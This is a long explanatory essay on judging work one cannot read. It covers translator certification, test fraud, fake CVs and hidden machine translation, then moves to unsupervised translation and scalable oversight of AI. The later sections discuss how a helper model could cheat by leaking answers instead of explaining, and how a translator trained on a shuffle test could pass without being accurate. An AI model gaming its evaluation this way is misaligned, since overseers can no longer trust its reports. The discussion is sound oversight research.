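Fewer than one in five candidates pass the association's exam. Many who fail have worked as translators for years, and the association suggests that the exam may be the first time a professional translator has evaluated their work. The association has an interest in making its certificate look demanding, and some good translators may do badly in exams. But if its explanation is right, these people found clients for years without anyone competent checking their translations, so a long career is a poor substitute for a test.

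Economists would call the certificate a signal. It helps a buyer only if poor translators find it harder to get than good ones do. The ATA allows one attempt a year in each language pair. A translator with an 80% chance of passing each attempt will probably pass by the second year, while one with a 5% chance would need 20 years on average.

Even an imperfect exam can be a useful filter. Suppose 30 of every 100 candidates are competent to do medical work, and the exam passes half of them and 3% of the rest. About 17 people pass, and 15 of them are competent. By looking up a certified translator in a directory instead of picking a random candidate, a hospital raises its chance of getting a competent one from 30% to 88%. It also excludes the 15 competent people who failed, which matters if few people translate the language.

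Some languages have no certification exam. In 2021, the ATA tested translation from English into Chinese and Spanish but not into Vietnamese or Somali. Where there is an exam, the standard may vary by language. The ATA Chronicle (2023) reports pass rates ranging from 4% for English into French to 44% for Chinese into English. It suggests that pent-up demand may raise the rate when a language pair is new, so the gap may be due more to differences in candidates than in the standard.

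In Australia, NAATI certifies translators who meet minimum standards of performance, according to the Victorian Government's *Appendix 2*. Translators must recertify every three years (Australian Translation Services, *How to Become a NAATI Translator or Interpreter in 2026?*, 2025). They do so through continuing professional development, so those who certified long ago are still active, but no examiner marks their recent work.

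None of this shows that certified translators do better work on ordinary jobs. To find out, researchers would have to compare jobs by certified and uncertified translators, using reviewers who did not know which was which. Andy Chan and Anthony Pym, the scholars who have applied signalling theory to translators, have mostly studied the market instead. *Perceived benefits of translator certification to stakeholders in the translation profession* (Chan, 2010) surveyed the managers who hire translators for agencies. When eight recruiters in Hong Kong ranked fictitious résumés, most considered certification an "add-on" and preferred a degree, partly because they misunderstood how certification worked. If recruiters do not value a certificate, good translators have less reason to get one.

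Pym et al. studied whether certification had stabilised the market in Australia. The country has perhaps the world's most developed certification system, yet up to a third of its translators and interpreters said they were likely to leave the sector. Pym et al. concluded from market data and interviews with 35 people that low pay, deceptive business practices and other pressures may be pushing the market down, and that no certification system could counter them all.

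### Stand-ins at the language test

A language test doesn't verify a candidate's ability if someone else takes it. During the war in Afghanistan, the contractor Mission Essential supplied the US Army with linguists, who worked mainly as interpreters. In 2008 it engaged a smaller company, FedSys, to recruit and train some of them. According to the government's account in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Subcontractor Supporting U.S. Army in Afghanistan Agrees to Forfeit*, FedSys staff put forward candidates whose Dari, Pashto or English was below the minimum, and had another person impersonate them in the first language test. The government says managers and recruiters collected fees and bonuses for candidates who passed.

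The government identified 14 recruiters, 43 candidates and two managers as part of the scheme, and five people pleaded guilty. FedSys gave up almost $3.5 million to settle the government's lawsuit, with no finding of liability.

Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that prosecutors had evidence that some interviews took place on phone numbers that did not match the candidates' own numbers or where they lived. An examiner could judge a speaker's Pashto but could not tell who was speaking. Prosecutors also said that some defendants had emailed each other translations of past test questions. The ATA guards against that by changing its exam passages every year.

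According to the government, FedSys's senior managers effectively ignored internal warnings until Mission Essential asked why so many candidates who had supposedly passed the first test were failing later ones.

In June 2021, a judge dismissed a separate case against six recruiters who had worked for a government contractor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Language Recruiters Indicted for Recruiting Unqualified Linguists*. She said the contractors should have discovered any unqualified recruits before they reached Afghanistan, according to the American Translators Association's *Federal Case Involving Linguist Recruiters Dismissed*. A hospital that relies on an agency's own language test should ask who checks candidates' identities and whether that person earns more when candidates pass.

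### Process standards

Some agencies advertise that they comply with ISO 17100, which sets requirements for how they work, including revision by a second person. Its European forerunner, EN 15038, also set criteria for translators. According to *Status and technology in the professionalisation of translators* (Pym, Orrego-Carmona and Torres-Simón, 2016), translators could qualify with a degree in translation, a degree in another subject and two years of documented experience, or five years of documented experience alone. Many people who fail the ATA exam already have the kind of experience that the last route relies on.

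An auditor who visits an agency sees diplomas on file, written procedures and records that a reviser signed off each job. From these the auditor can tell that the agency has a revision step, which is useful because some low-bidding agencies have none, but not whether the reviser of a particular Chinese discharge sheet compared it with the English or glanced at it for a minute.

Australia is introducing its own scheme for agencies. NAATI (2026) published the government's reasons, including findings that users cannot reliably assess the quality of language services and that purchasing rules reward low cost over quality. The people consulted strongly supported minimum service conditions, mandatory briefings for translators and interpreters, and independent complaints procedures. They also preferred an Australian framework to relying on ISO standards alone.

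Officials considered making endorsement compulsory for publicly funded work. They thought this would give the strongest assurance but might drive out small providers, so they chose a voluntary scheme. Better briefings and working conditions probably help translators work carefully, but the analysis's "clear net public benefit" is still a forecast. A review due in the scheme's first year will draw on complaints data, practitioner engagement and government feedback, none of which requires anyone to reread a translation.

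### The English court contract

In 2011, the British Ministry of Justice hired a small company, Applied Language Solutions, to supply interpreters to courts in England and Wales. The main contract was worth an estimated £90 million over five years. The National Audit Office's *The Ministry of Justice's language services contract* (2012) describes how almost every check on the supplier failed. Most of the work was interpreting, but a buyer of written translations could make the same mistakes.

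Under the old system, courts booked many interpreters from a national register that required qualifications and experience. But some courts used out-of-date paper copies, and in a few cases impostors had stood in for interpreters without security staff noticing. ALS promised to assess every interpreter before they worked on the contract, whatever qualifications they already had. Its bid was the cheapest and scored highest on everything else.

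The ministry took ALS's word that the company's assessments were appropriate. Officials were reassured because ALS had consulted a university specialist, but they did not ask to see his full views. He later told the auditors that he had "profound reservations" about parts of the scheme, which ALS had not passed on.

The ministry started with courts in the north-west of England in December 2011, and things went reasonably well. This gave it confidence about the rest of the country, but ALS was most likely to succeed in the north-west, where it was based, had the most interpreters and had held its largest public contract. The courts are also quiet at Christmas.

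ALS had also told officials that about 2,600 interpreters were registered with it. Being on the old register meant that someone had checked an interpreter's qualifications, but registering with ALS meant only that the interpreter had expressed an interest in working for the company. The ministry thought it needed at least 1,200 interpreters. By mid-January 2012 ALS had assessed and marked only about 280 to the standard required for courts, but the contract still went live across the country on 30 January.

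ALS filled 58% of bookings in February, against a target of 98%. It had no way to assess interpreters in many rare languages and had not told the ministry. In at least 50 cases it had no record of an interpreter's qualifications or criminal-record check. The auditors found this in June, before the ministry had used its right to inspect the company.

The contract set performance targets, but none for interpreting quality, because quality was hard to measure and the ministry assumed that the assessments would ensure it. Court staff made about 5,000 complaints in six months. About 2,300 were about particular interpreters, and only about 9% of those concerned quality. Court clerks can see when an interpreter has not arrived but usually cannot tell whether one is translating accurately, so the low share of quality complaints may not mean that the interpreting was mostly good.

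The Daily Echo's *Report slams court translation contract* (2012) describes a murder trial in Winchester where a man came to interpret because his wife, the real interpreter, was busy elsewhere. He mistranslated several key words and phrases, and the judge temporarily stopped the trial. Checking the wife's qualifications would not have shown the court whether her husband could interpret.

The contract also pushed good interpreters away. Under its original terms, their average income would have fallen by about 20%, and many on the old register refused to work for ALS. By May 2012 only about 13% had agreed to do so, although the company had already improved its pay. This resembles the market for lemons, in which low prices drive out good sellers, but the refusal was also an organised protest.

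The ministry later began checking interpreters' security clearance itself, according to the National Audit Office's *The Ministry of Justice's contract for language services*. Significantly more interpreters were also available by then, though problems remained.

### Who does the test piece

A hospital choosing an agency can ask it to translate a sample page. Ward staff cannot judge the result, so the hospital needs a bilingual reviewer, but only once instead of for every job.

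The agency can give the sample to its best translator and the paid work to someone cheaper. Suppose its best Chinese translator makes a serious error in 1% of sentences and its typical translator in 5%. On a 30-sentence sample, the best translator has a 74% chance of making no serious errors and the typical one has a 21% chance. The hospital sees a sample with no serious errors and expects an error rate of 1%, but the paid work has a rate of 5%. The agency hasn't lied, and it may think of this as simply showing its best work.

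The translation company Lionbridge says in *How to Assess Translation Quality Without a Test Translation* that companies typically take specialists off paid projects to do samples, which can make an agency look better than it is. It argues that samples can also make an agency look worse, because clients rarely provide a glossary, answer questions or allow enough time. Lionbridge would prefer not to do unpaid samples, but both points are plausible, and the buyer cannot tell which effect is larger.

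Lionbridge suggests two alternatives to the sample page. The first, asking for translations that the agency did for similar clients, has the same flaw, because the agency chooses which ones to show. The second, a small paid pilot, is better. Two agencies each translate a real text of under 1,000 words, and native speakers with university-level language skills review the results. But the agencies know they are being tested and may assign their best people.

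The hospital can reduce this problem with a contract that names the translator who did the pilot and requires the agency to ask before using anyone else. It can also, without telling the agency, have a reviewer read an ordinary job a few months later. If the pilot was excellent and the later job is poor, the hospital should ask who translated each.

### References, ratings and repeat business

Checking a reference costs even less than commissioning a test piece, but it may not show whether the agency's translations are accurate. Suppose the hospital phones another of the agency's clients, perhaps a clinic, and hears that the agency is excellent. If nobody at the clinic reads Chinese, its staff know only that the agency delivered on time, answered emails politely and charged what it had quoted, all of which an agency can do while delivering raw machine translation.

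NAATI advises buyers to treat late delivery, poor communication, defensive behaviour and refusal to make changes as warning signs, which shows how much buyers depend on such signs. These can point to a careless translator. But a good translator should refuse a change that would make the text wrong, and a client who cannot read the text may mistake this for stubbornness and give a better reference to a translator who accepts every suggestion.

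The hospital can learn more from the call by asking whether anyone who reads Chinese checked the work, and what they found. A clinic whose bilingual nurse reads every sheet is a valuable referee, but ten clients who have never had a sheet checked can tell the hospital little more than one could. The agency chooses which clients to suggest, so the hospital should ask for a list and pick from it.

Online ratings add more opinions of the same kind. ProZ, a website where clients find translators, claimed 687,530 registered users in 2014, while Pym and colleagues estimated that the world needed only about 333,000 full-time professional translators and interpreters. Clients can leave feedback, but translators decide whether to show it on their profiles. The site lists paying members above non-paying ones, whatever their expertise, and a client who starts at the top of the list may not realise this.

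ProZ also gives translators points when colleagues accept their answers to questions about difficult terms. These points are better evidence of skill than client feedback, because the people awarding them usually know the languages. But they aren't evidence of effort, since a translator who answers public questions well can still do careless work for clients.

Repeat business has the same weakness as a reference. A client that has used an agency for ten years knows that it delivers on time, but has learned about its accuracy only if mistakes came to light. Many of the people best placed to notice mistakes were patients who could not read the English original.

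### Stolen CVs

Sometimes the credentials are real but belong to someone else. Pym and colleagues describe fake agencies that take a translator's CV, change the email address and sometimes the name, win jobs with it, and send the client unedited machine translation. One swindler put a new name on an ATA certificate. Others claimed to have worked for multinationals so large that nobody could check.

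Volunteers have tracked these thefts since 2014 in the Translator Scammers Directory. By the end of 2022 they had listed more than 21,470 email addresses and 5,927 fake CVs, according to Slator's *Translation CV Scam*. They reported that, as far as they knew, no such swindler had been paid that year, because translators and agencies had learned to recognise them. But the volunteers would not know about a client who paid without suspecting fraud, and a hospital buying its first Chinese translation has had less practice at spotting fake CVs than an agency that sees them every week.

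Asking for more documents does not help much, because thieves often hold copies of the real translator's identity papers and certificates. Slator reports that thieves always refuse phone and video calls, and the directory recommends a video call as the best defence. In the cases Pym and colleagues examined, a computer or phone number in the wrong country usually exposed the thief.

The ward can catch most of these thefts by looking the translator up in the certifying body's own directory and writing to the address listed there, rather than using the contact details on the CV. TBIJ (2025), a British investigative news organisation, describes a similar case involving a lawyer. A man looking for cheap legal advice on the freelance site Fiverr found a profile with a solicitor's real name and registration number. The answers he got "felt like a chatbot", and the account's owner would not speak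 on the phone. He called the solicitor's firm, which told him the profile was fake.

### Machine translation sold as human work

A translator whose identity and certificate are genuine can also paste the discharge sheet into a chatbot and charge for human work. There seems to be no reliable figure for how often this happens, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly indirect. In guidance from January 2026, NAATI warns buyers about unedited machine translation. GTS Translation, an agency, reported in January 2025 that people applying for work under stolen identities were using AI to write their letters, but this does not show how they would have translated.

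A lack of proven cases is not very reassuring, because clients who cannot read a translation would struggle to find them. Even interpreters in the 2026 trial of discharge instructions often mistook machine translations for professional ones. A buyer can notice a suspiciously fast delivery, but a vendor can avoid this by waiting a few days to send the file.

An agency that hides its use of machine translation harms the hospital even if the Chinese is right. Machine translation may be good enough for the job, and a translator who corrects it carefully may produce an excellent text, but the hospital pays for attention that nobody gave the text and cannot take the extra precautions that machine translation calls for. NAATI advises buyers to get a second review of anything a translator produced with AI. In the United States, federal rules require a qualified person to review machine translations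 of critical health documents, but not human ones, so an agency that hides its use of a machine also hides the need for this review.

Before ordering, the hospital should ask in writing whether the vendor uses machine translation. An honest vendor will then tell the hospital what to have reviewed, and a vendor that lies will have broken the contract, not just withheld information.

### When reputation keeps a vendor careful

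Fear of losing a client can make a vendor careful even if it has no conscience. Suppose an agency saves an amount *g* by cheating on a job, the client's future business is worth *V* in profit, and the client discovers the cheating and leaves with probability *d*. Cheating then pays if

*g* > *d* × *V*

If the agency saves $60 by skipping the human translator and the hospital's future business is worth $1,000, cheating pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 6%. On a ward where nobody reads Chinese, that chance may be close to zero. A bigger contract would deter cheating only if there were some chance of discovery.

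An occasional independent review can therefore also protect pages the reviewer doesn't read. If a reviewer reads one sheet in ten at random and always recognises careless work, the chance of discovery is 10%, and in this example the agency does better by being honest. If the reviewer recognises careless work only half the time, the chance falls to 5% and the agency again does better by cheating.

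A client who orders only one translation has no future business to withdraw. The client has to hope that the vendor worries about its reputation with other clients, but a bad translation harms that reputation only if the client discovers the problem and tells them.

### An experiment with sellers who could cheat

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested what keeps sellers honest in an experiment with 936 students. Half were buyers and half sellers, and they traded for 16 rounds in groups of eight. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to need a cheap or an expensive treatment, but only the seller could find out which. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6, and sellers set their own prices. A buyer whose problem was solved received 10 points minus the price. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

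A seller could give the cheap treatment to someone who needed the expensive one, and charge for the expensive one. This is much like charging for careful human work and delivering raw machine output. The researchers switched four conditions on and off in all 16 combinations:

- liability, which forced sellers to provide a treatment that solved the problem
- verifiability, which meant that sellers could charge only for the treatment they had given
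- reputation, which let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before
- competition, which let buyers choose among four sellers after seeing their prices

The table shows the main results. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment to a buyer who needed the expensive one. The last column shows the share of the possible benefit from trading that the group achieved.

| Conditions | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Possible benefit achieved |
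|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |

Reputation led more buyers to trade, but sellers undertreated them about as often as before. Buyers earned 0.75 points a round on average, less than half what they would have received by refusing to trade. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that being able to recognise sellers may have made buyers too trusting. Reputation did make sellers overcharge less often for the cheap treatment, and undertreatment fell to 36% when reputation, competition and verifiability were all present.

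A likely reason they give for the weak effect is that buyers could not always detect cheating. Reputation helped a lot in similar experiments where buyers always found out. Here, a buyer who needed only the cheap treatment could not tell whether the seller would have given it to everyone, regardless of need. Buyers also knew only their own history with a seller, so public reviews might have worked better.

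A hospital is in a worse position than these buyers, who learned after every round whether the treatment had solved their problem. The hospital may never learn that a patient misread a sheet because of the translation.

Competition mainly lowered prices. With competition alone, buyers paid an average of 5.35 points, but the expensive treatment cost sellers 6 points, so they lost money by providing it to buyers who needed it. A hospital that takes the lowest bid may put a translator in the same position.

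Some sellers were honest without any pressure. When none of the four conditions applied, about a quarter of the sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, and about another quarter gave everyone the cheap one. The sellers were students playing for about 14 euros, so we cannot use these shares to estimate how many translators are honest.

### Liability

Liability worked far better than anything else in the experiment, partly because the rules made undertreatment impossible. It raised the average price from 7.08 points to 7.77, but buyers still earned about twice as much as they did without it. To hold a translator liable, a real hospital has to find the error, show that the translator made it and prove that it did harm. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that strict liability requires an outcome that a court can verify, and that a patient's recovery often also depends on the patient's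 behaviour. For example, a patient who took the wrong dose may have misread a correctly translated sheet.

Even so, liability can deter cheating when reputation cannot, because the penalty can exceed the value of the client's future business. In the earlier example, the agency saved $60 by cheating and risked losing $1,000 in profit. If it also had to pay the hospital $5,000 for a proven breach, cheating would become unprofitable once the chance of discovery passed 1%, rather than 6%. Liability helps a hospital that orders only one translation even more, since it has no other threat to make.

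A penalty works only if it is large enough and the buyer enforces it. The Ministry of Justice could withhold payments when ALS performed badly, but it waived about £11,000 of penalties in the first months. It said it did so because Capita, the company's new owner, had committed an extra £3.5 million to fixing the service. In May and June 2012 the ministry collected £2,200. Penalties of that size would hardly matter to a company with a £90 million contract.

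Liability works better against carelessness than against lack of skill. A translator who fears a lawsuit may reread the line about the kidney medicine, but rereading won't help one who never learned what "hold" means on a hospital ward. An exam is better at screening out that translator. A translator who distorts a sentence on purpose may be certified, well reviewed and under contract, and has little to fear from liability if the change is likely to go unnoticed.

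## Checking a translation when nobody knows both languages

Every check of meaning relies on someone who knows both languages. Back-translators and independent reviewers know both themselves. Quality-estimation software learned from bilingual people's ratings, and Google Translate learned largely from texts that people had translated. The doctor reads no Chinese, but she can find someone who does. Nobody can translate the calls of sperm whales, so a researcher who builds a whale-to-English translator has no one to review its output.

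### A model fluent in English and Klingon

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the problem in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020). Suppose we have plenty of text in English and in Klingon, an alien language, but no translations between them and no one who speaks both. We train a language model on all of this text, and it becomes fluent in each language. It should then be able to translate Klingon into English, but it is unclear how to train it to do this as well as it can.

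Christiano wants a model to explain what words mean as well as translate each sentence. If English has no word for a Klingon animal, the model should describe the animal as small, familiar to most Klingon speakers and perhaps a bit like a frog, and make clear that the description is uncertain. Methods for learning to translate from unmatched texts already existed in 2020, but as far as he knew they could not produce such explanations. He also doubted that they used everything the model had learned.

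Developers often train models by having people choose the better of two answers. That fails here because someone who knows no Klingon cannot tell which of two English explanations is right, and would probably choose the more convincing one.

A debate between two models doesn't easily solve this. Suppose one argues that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". A human judge needs them to narrow the dispute to a point he can check. They could quote sentences containing "qapla", but each is weak evidence, so the judge would have to weigh a great many. To interpret any one of them, he would also need to know what the other words mean, and the debaters may disagree about those too. The models may also be unable to find the evidence, just as someone who speaks Spanish and English cannot list all the texts from which she learned what a Spanish word means.

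### Predicting the next Klingon word

Christiano's tentative solution uses a second model, the helper:

1. While the main model learns Klingon, developers train the helper to explain Klingon phrases in English.
2. A person reads a Klingon passage with the helper's explanations and guesses the next word.
3. Developers adjust the helper to improve the person's guesses.
4. The person uses the same helper to judge proposed translations, and these judgments train the translator.

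The advantage is that anyone can check a guess against the Klingon text. If the helper said "qapla" meant "defeat", the person would keep expecting mourning where the text describes a feast.

A commenter on the post pointed out how a helper could cheat. Suppose the passage is a list of fruit and the next word is Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could give the person that word, or claim that the passage discusses a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. The person would guess correctly either way without learning what the passage means. Another commenter worried that a set of wrong explanations could fit together so well that the person could never detect them, but thought wrong meanings would often lead to wrong guesses.

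Christiano himself had seen that the helper could be another copy of the Klingon model unless developers can favour helpers that explain over helpers that only predict. He knew of no credible way to do that for complex programs, and called the whole scheme a "vague hope".

Other suggestions were to have the model write an English–Klingon dictionary, or to have two models write rival dictionaries and a judge decide which was more useful for a random passage. Christiano replied that this was nearly his own proposal, with three differences. The helper should learn alongside the main model, because repeated debates over whole dictionaries would take too many resources. It should answer questions, because a dictionary leaves out most of what a speaker knows. And it should probably be judged by whether it helps someone predict the next word. He conceded that his post had been a little too pessimistic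 about translation, where a crude preference for helpers that explain terms might be enough.

Even a helper that explains honestly may not settle what "qapla" means. Predicting the text that follows can distinguish "great success" from "minor success" only if Klingon writers tend to write different things after each, and the difference may be too slight for a person to use.

### Whether fluency in both languages is enough

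Christiano assumed that a model fluent in two languages has most of what it needs to translate between them. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a test close to his example, using human languages. Removing all bilingual documents from a model's training data cut its average BLEU score for translation from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that pair a text with its translation, at most 17% of the bilingual material, raised the score to 20.2.

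The model trained without bilingual documents could still translate to some extent. When asked to translate English into German, it wrote German less than half the time. When it did, it scored 18.5, against 25.1 for the model trained on all the documents. Much of the drop in performance therefore came from answering in the wrong language, which supports Christiano's view that a model may have an ability that developers struggle to bring out. English and German share names, numerals and many related words, so Klingon would be harder.

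Today's commercial models are poor evidence about Klingon because their training data includes so many translations. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) found that models more often translated a word correctly if their training data included bilingual clues to it. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models translate through internal features shared between languages. A model's ability in each language separately predicted its translation scores about as well as a formula that also allowed for the particular pair. This suggests that a model fluent in English and Klingon needs no mechanism specific to that pair, but Brinton and colleagues note that models may need translated texts to develop the shared features.

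Developers could instead train a model on languages they can check and hope that the skill carries over. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues rewarded models for translations that resembled correct ones, and the models became better at translating languages they had not been trained on. However, the prompts contained detailed linguistic information about each language, and nobody in Christiano's example knows enough about Klingon to write that.

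### When the texts alone determine the meaning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, worked out when translation without a bilingual is possible in principle. They belong to Project CETI, which records sperm whales off Dominica. Their simplest example uses four English sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysids (small crustaceans). It also has three Welsh ones:

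- *bwytaodd siarc siarc*
- *bwytaodd eog bennog*
- *bwytaodd siarc eog*

*Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, and only "sharks" does so in the English sentences. *Eog* must then be "salmon", because it is the only other animal that appears with *siarc*, which leaves "herring" for *bennog*. These matches are roughly correct, and finding them did not require anyone who knew both languages.

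Without the first Welsh sentence, the other two could still mean that sharks eat salmon and salmon eat herring, but they could equally well mean that salmon eat herring and herring eat mysids. Both translations are internally consistent and agree with the English sentences about who eats whom. *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (2018) describes this ambiguity for unmatched data in general and notes that it does not depend on the size of the training set.

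Goldwasser and colleagues extend the example to a large network of such facts. If a learner picks the translator whose output is most plausible in English, its error rate is at most a constant times

log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Here *n* is the number of things that English can name, *r* is the number that the other language can name, and *m* is the number of sentences collected in that language. *d* is the average number of facts about each thing, and α, which ranges from just above 0 to 1, measures how much the two languages agree on the facts.

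Collecting more sentences shrinks only the second term. The first shrinks only if the languages agree on more facts or contain more facts about each thing. A rich language is easier to decipher than a simple one because each word occurs in more combinations, and a wrong guess contradicts more of them. Goldwasser and colleagues also study a second model, which assumes nothing about the structure of the whales' language. They prove that no method can reduce the error below a certain limit in this model, because the texts leave some ambiguities unresolved.

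Both results assume that the correct translator is among the candidates, and neither shows that a computer could find it in a reasonable time. In older experiments with human languages, systems translated poorly when the two sets of texts covered different subjects. In *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020), a system trained on two sets of texts from the same field, with no sentences in common, averaged a BLEU score of 38. With texts from different fields, it averaged 8, and single runs ranged from 0 to 17. Whale communication and English writing presumably overlap even less in subject matter.

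Sperm whale communication may also have too little structure to rule out wrong translations, unless the whales combine or vary their codas (short patterns of clicks) in ways that carry meaning. According to Maier (2026), in *Listening to the Deep*, biologists have catalogued about 22 types of coda, two of which make up about two thirds of recordings, and nobody knows what any of them means.

### Shuffling a conversation

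In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) proposed a test that needs only the English output. The translator translates each turn of a conversation without seeing the others. A judge then compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns shuffled, and picks the order that makes more sense. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the original order.

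In one of the paper's imaginary conversations, a young whale wants to dive, its mother objects that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the young whale replies that it was fifty. The replies make sense only in that order. If a translator invented each turn separately, the lines would be unrelated, and a judge comparing the original order with a shuffled one would pick the original about half the time. A score reliably above 0.5 therefore shows that the translation preserves some information from the calls. It takes many conversations to tell such a score from chance. If the judge compared each of 100 invented conversations with one shuffled version, it would still pick the original order 60 or more times in about 3% of such tests.

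A low score proves little, since a perfect translation can also score 0.5. This could happen if cows only tell each other "I'm here. Where are you?", because the order would hardly matter.

Paradise and colleagues tried the test on human languages, where they could compare the results with known translations. They took ten Wikipedia articles in each of ten languages with little text online, and had 15 OpenAI models translate each of the first six paragraphs separately into English. GPT-5, acting as judge, compared each translation with ten shuffled versions. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order, because some models tend to pick the first option. GPT-4 separately scored every translation against the English version of the article.

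They also had GPT-5 invent ten languages for alien species, to imitate how different whales are from people. In one, each speaker is a cluster of up to 64 stones that communicates through tremors in the rock. For these ten languages, the models translated sentences instead of paragraphs.

| | Wikipedia | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 picks the right order of the English originals | 96% | 94% |
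| Correlation with GPT-4's scores, averaged by translator | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with GPT-4's scores, averaged by language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For single Wikipedia articles the correlation was only 0.54, partly because the English articles are not exact translations of the others. Like automatic quality scores, the test is much better for ranking translators than for judging a single text. The ranking was also fairly easy, because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.

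The tests on invented languages are weaker evidence about translating whale communication than they look. Each translator received a description of the language and its speakers that ran to at least 67,000 characters, and nobody can write such a description for whales. In addition, GPT-5 created the languages and their English versions, acted as one of the translators, and judged the results.

The test works best when a model has invented the content outright. One article in Santali, an Indian language, was about a disused railway in the city of Patna. Given all six paragraphs at once, GPT-3.5 wrote an essay about forest people and wild animals, GPT-4 wrote about a religion, and GPT-5 wrote about the railway. Someone who knows no Santali could not tell which subject was right. When the models translated one paragraph at a time, GPT-3.5's subjects included a forest fire, an uprising and a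 fable about a thirsty crow, while GPT-5 stayed with the railway throughout.

### A consistent mistake

Testing whether a translation makes more sense in its original order than in any other misses errors that don't affect which order reads best. Suppose a whale translator turns every "breath" into "heartbeat". The mother objects that they surfaced ten heartbeats ago, and the young whale answers fifty. The original order still makes the most sense, so the wrong translation passes as easily as the right one. The test also would not settle whether "qapla" means great or minor success, or detect that a discharge sheet wrongly says "keep taking the kidney medicine".

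GPT-5's translation of the Santali railway article may contain an error that shuffling would not reveal, because the dates stay in sequence. In the translation, passenger trains began in 1974 and goods trains in 1990. In the English article, passenger trains ran until 1974 and goods trains until the early 1990s. GPT-5 may have reversed the meaning, or "began" may come from the Santali article itself.

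Checking plausibility can catch some consistent mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues used GPT-3 to calculate the probability of a short text in which a speaker returns from the reef and mentions seeing turtles there. Changing "reef" to "ocean basin" throughout made the text about a thousand times less likely, presumably because turtles do not live that deep. The researchers expect false translations to become easier to detect as the number of texts grows. The shuffle test cannot detect this kind of mistake because it compares two orders of the same sentences, and an implausible detail counts equally against both. Anyone checking a translation should therefore test its plausibility as well. But plausibility depends on what English speakers already know, and they know far more about turtles than about what whales discuss. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest that two beings could talk through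 a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

### If the translator sees the other turns

The test works only if the translator sees each turn separately. A translator that sees the whole conversation can invent a coherent story, and the turns will then make more sense in their original order even though nothing in the story came from the whales. GPT-3.5's essay on wild animals shows how readily a model invents coherent text, even when nobody is trying to pass a test.

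Keeping the turns apart also makes translation harder. "It was fifty breaths" means little to a translator that has not seen the previous turn. A developer may want to give the finished translator the whole conversation, but the score would then have been measured on a more restricted system.

A turn can reveal its position in a conversation even when it is separated from the others. Paradise and colleagues mention a language in which each turn begins with a higher number than the last. A translator that could translate only the numbers could get a perfect score. They expect a researcher to notice this by reading the output, which is reasonable for numbers. The problem would be harder to notice if recordings grew louder as the whales approached the microphone, and the translator turned loudness into a story about a journey.

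### Training a translator to pass

Paradise and colleagues suggest that the test could also help to train translators, and they offer a theorem about learning from recordings. If researchers choose the translator with the lowest loss on *m* recorded conversations, then with probability 1 − δ its loss on new ones will exceed the lowest possible by at most

√(2 ln(*F*/δ) / *m*)

where *F* is the number of translators they chose from. Loss can be the share of comparisons that the original order fails to win, or another measure. They use this to argue that researchers can learn from recordings alone, without playing sounds to whales. In their example, a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as a playback experiment. A quarter of the playback budget, spent on recordings, then gives a loss at most about 0.05 worse.

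The theorem shows that a translator that passes on enough old conversations will probably pass on new ones. This is also true of a translator that passes for the wrong reason, so the theorem does not show that a translator with a low loss is accurate.

Training would favour such translators if they were easier to find than accurate ones. Suppose whales tend to open an exchange with one coda and close it with another. A translator could learn to render the first as "Good morning" and the second as "Good night", whatever the codas mean, and score above 0.5. Unlike the networks that turned photographs into maps, it would not need to hide a code. A second judge would not help much, because "Good morning" belongs before "Good night".

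Rewarding plausibility alone would be worse because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, a translator free to discard information could turn every call into "Hello". That translator would get no credit on the shuffle test, since shuffling identical turns changes nothing. Researchers could also train only simple translators, which are less able to invent a story, and use the shuffle test only on translators that were not trained or selected using it.

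Researchers can check some translations against what the whales do. If a translator swaps "dive" and "surface" throughout, the conversations may still read well, but depth recorders would show whales going down after announcing that they were coming up. Project CETI plans to put tags on the whales that record sound and video. Playing calls back to the whales would test more translations, but it can harm the animals. Paradise and colleagues cite a study in which male sperm whales broke off their dives when they heard killer whales.

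## What these checks teach about overseeing AI

Someone who asks an AI model for a computer program or a legal opinion may be as unable to judge the result as a doctor who can't read Chinese is to judge a page of it. AI researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. They want methods that keep working after models surpass the people who correct and score them.

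Most translation checks have a close equivalent in AI oversight, and several fail there in the same way. But a computer can check the work completely for some AI tasks, which nobody can do for a translation.

### Non-experts supervise, then experts grade

Researchers can tell whether an oversight method works only if someone knows the right answers. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing such methods on tasks that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts supervise the model however they like, but they may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a model give only sound medical advice. A method that keeps succeeding in such trials might also work where no expert can grade the answer.

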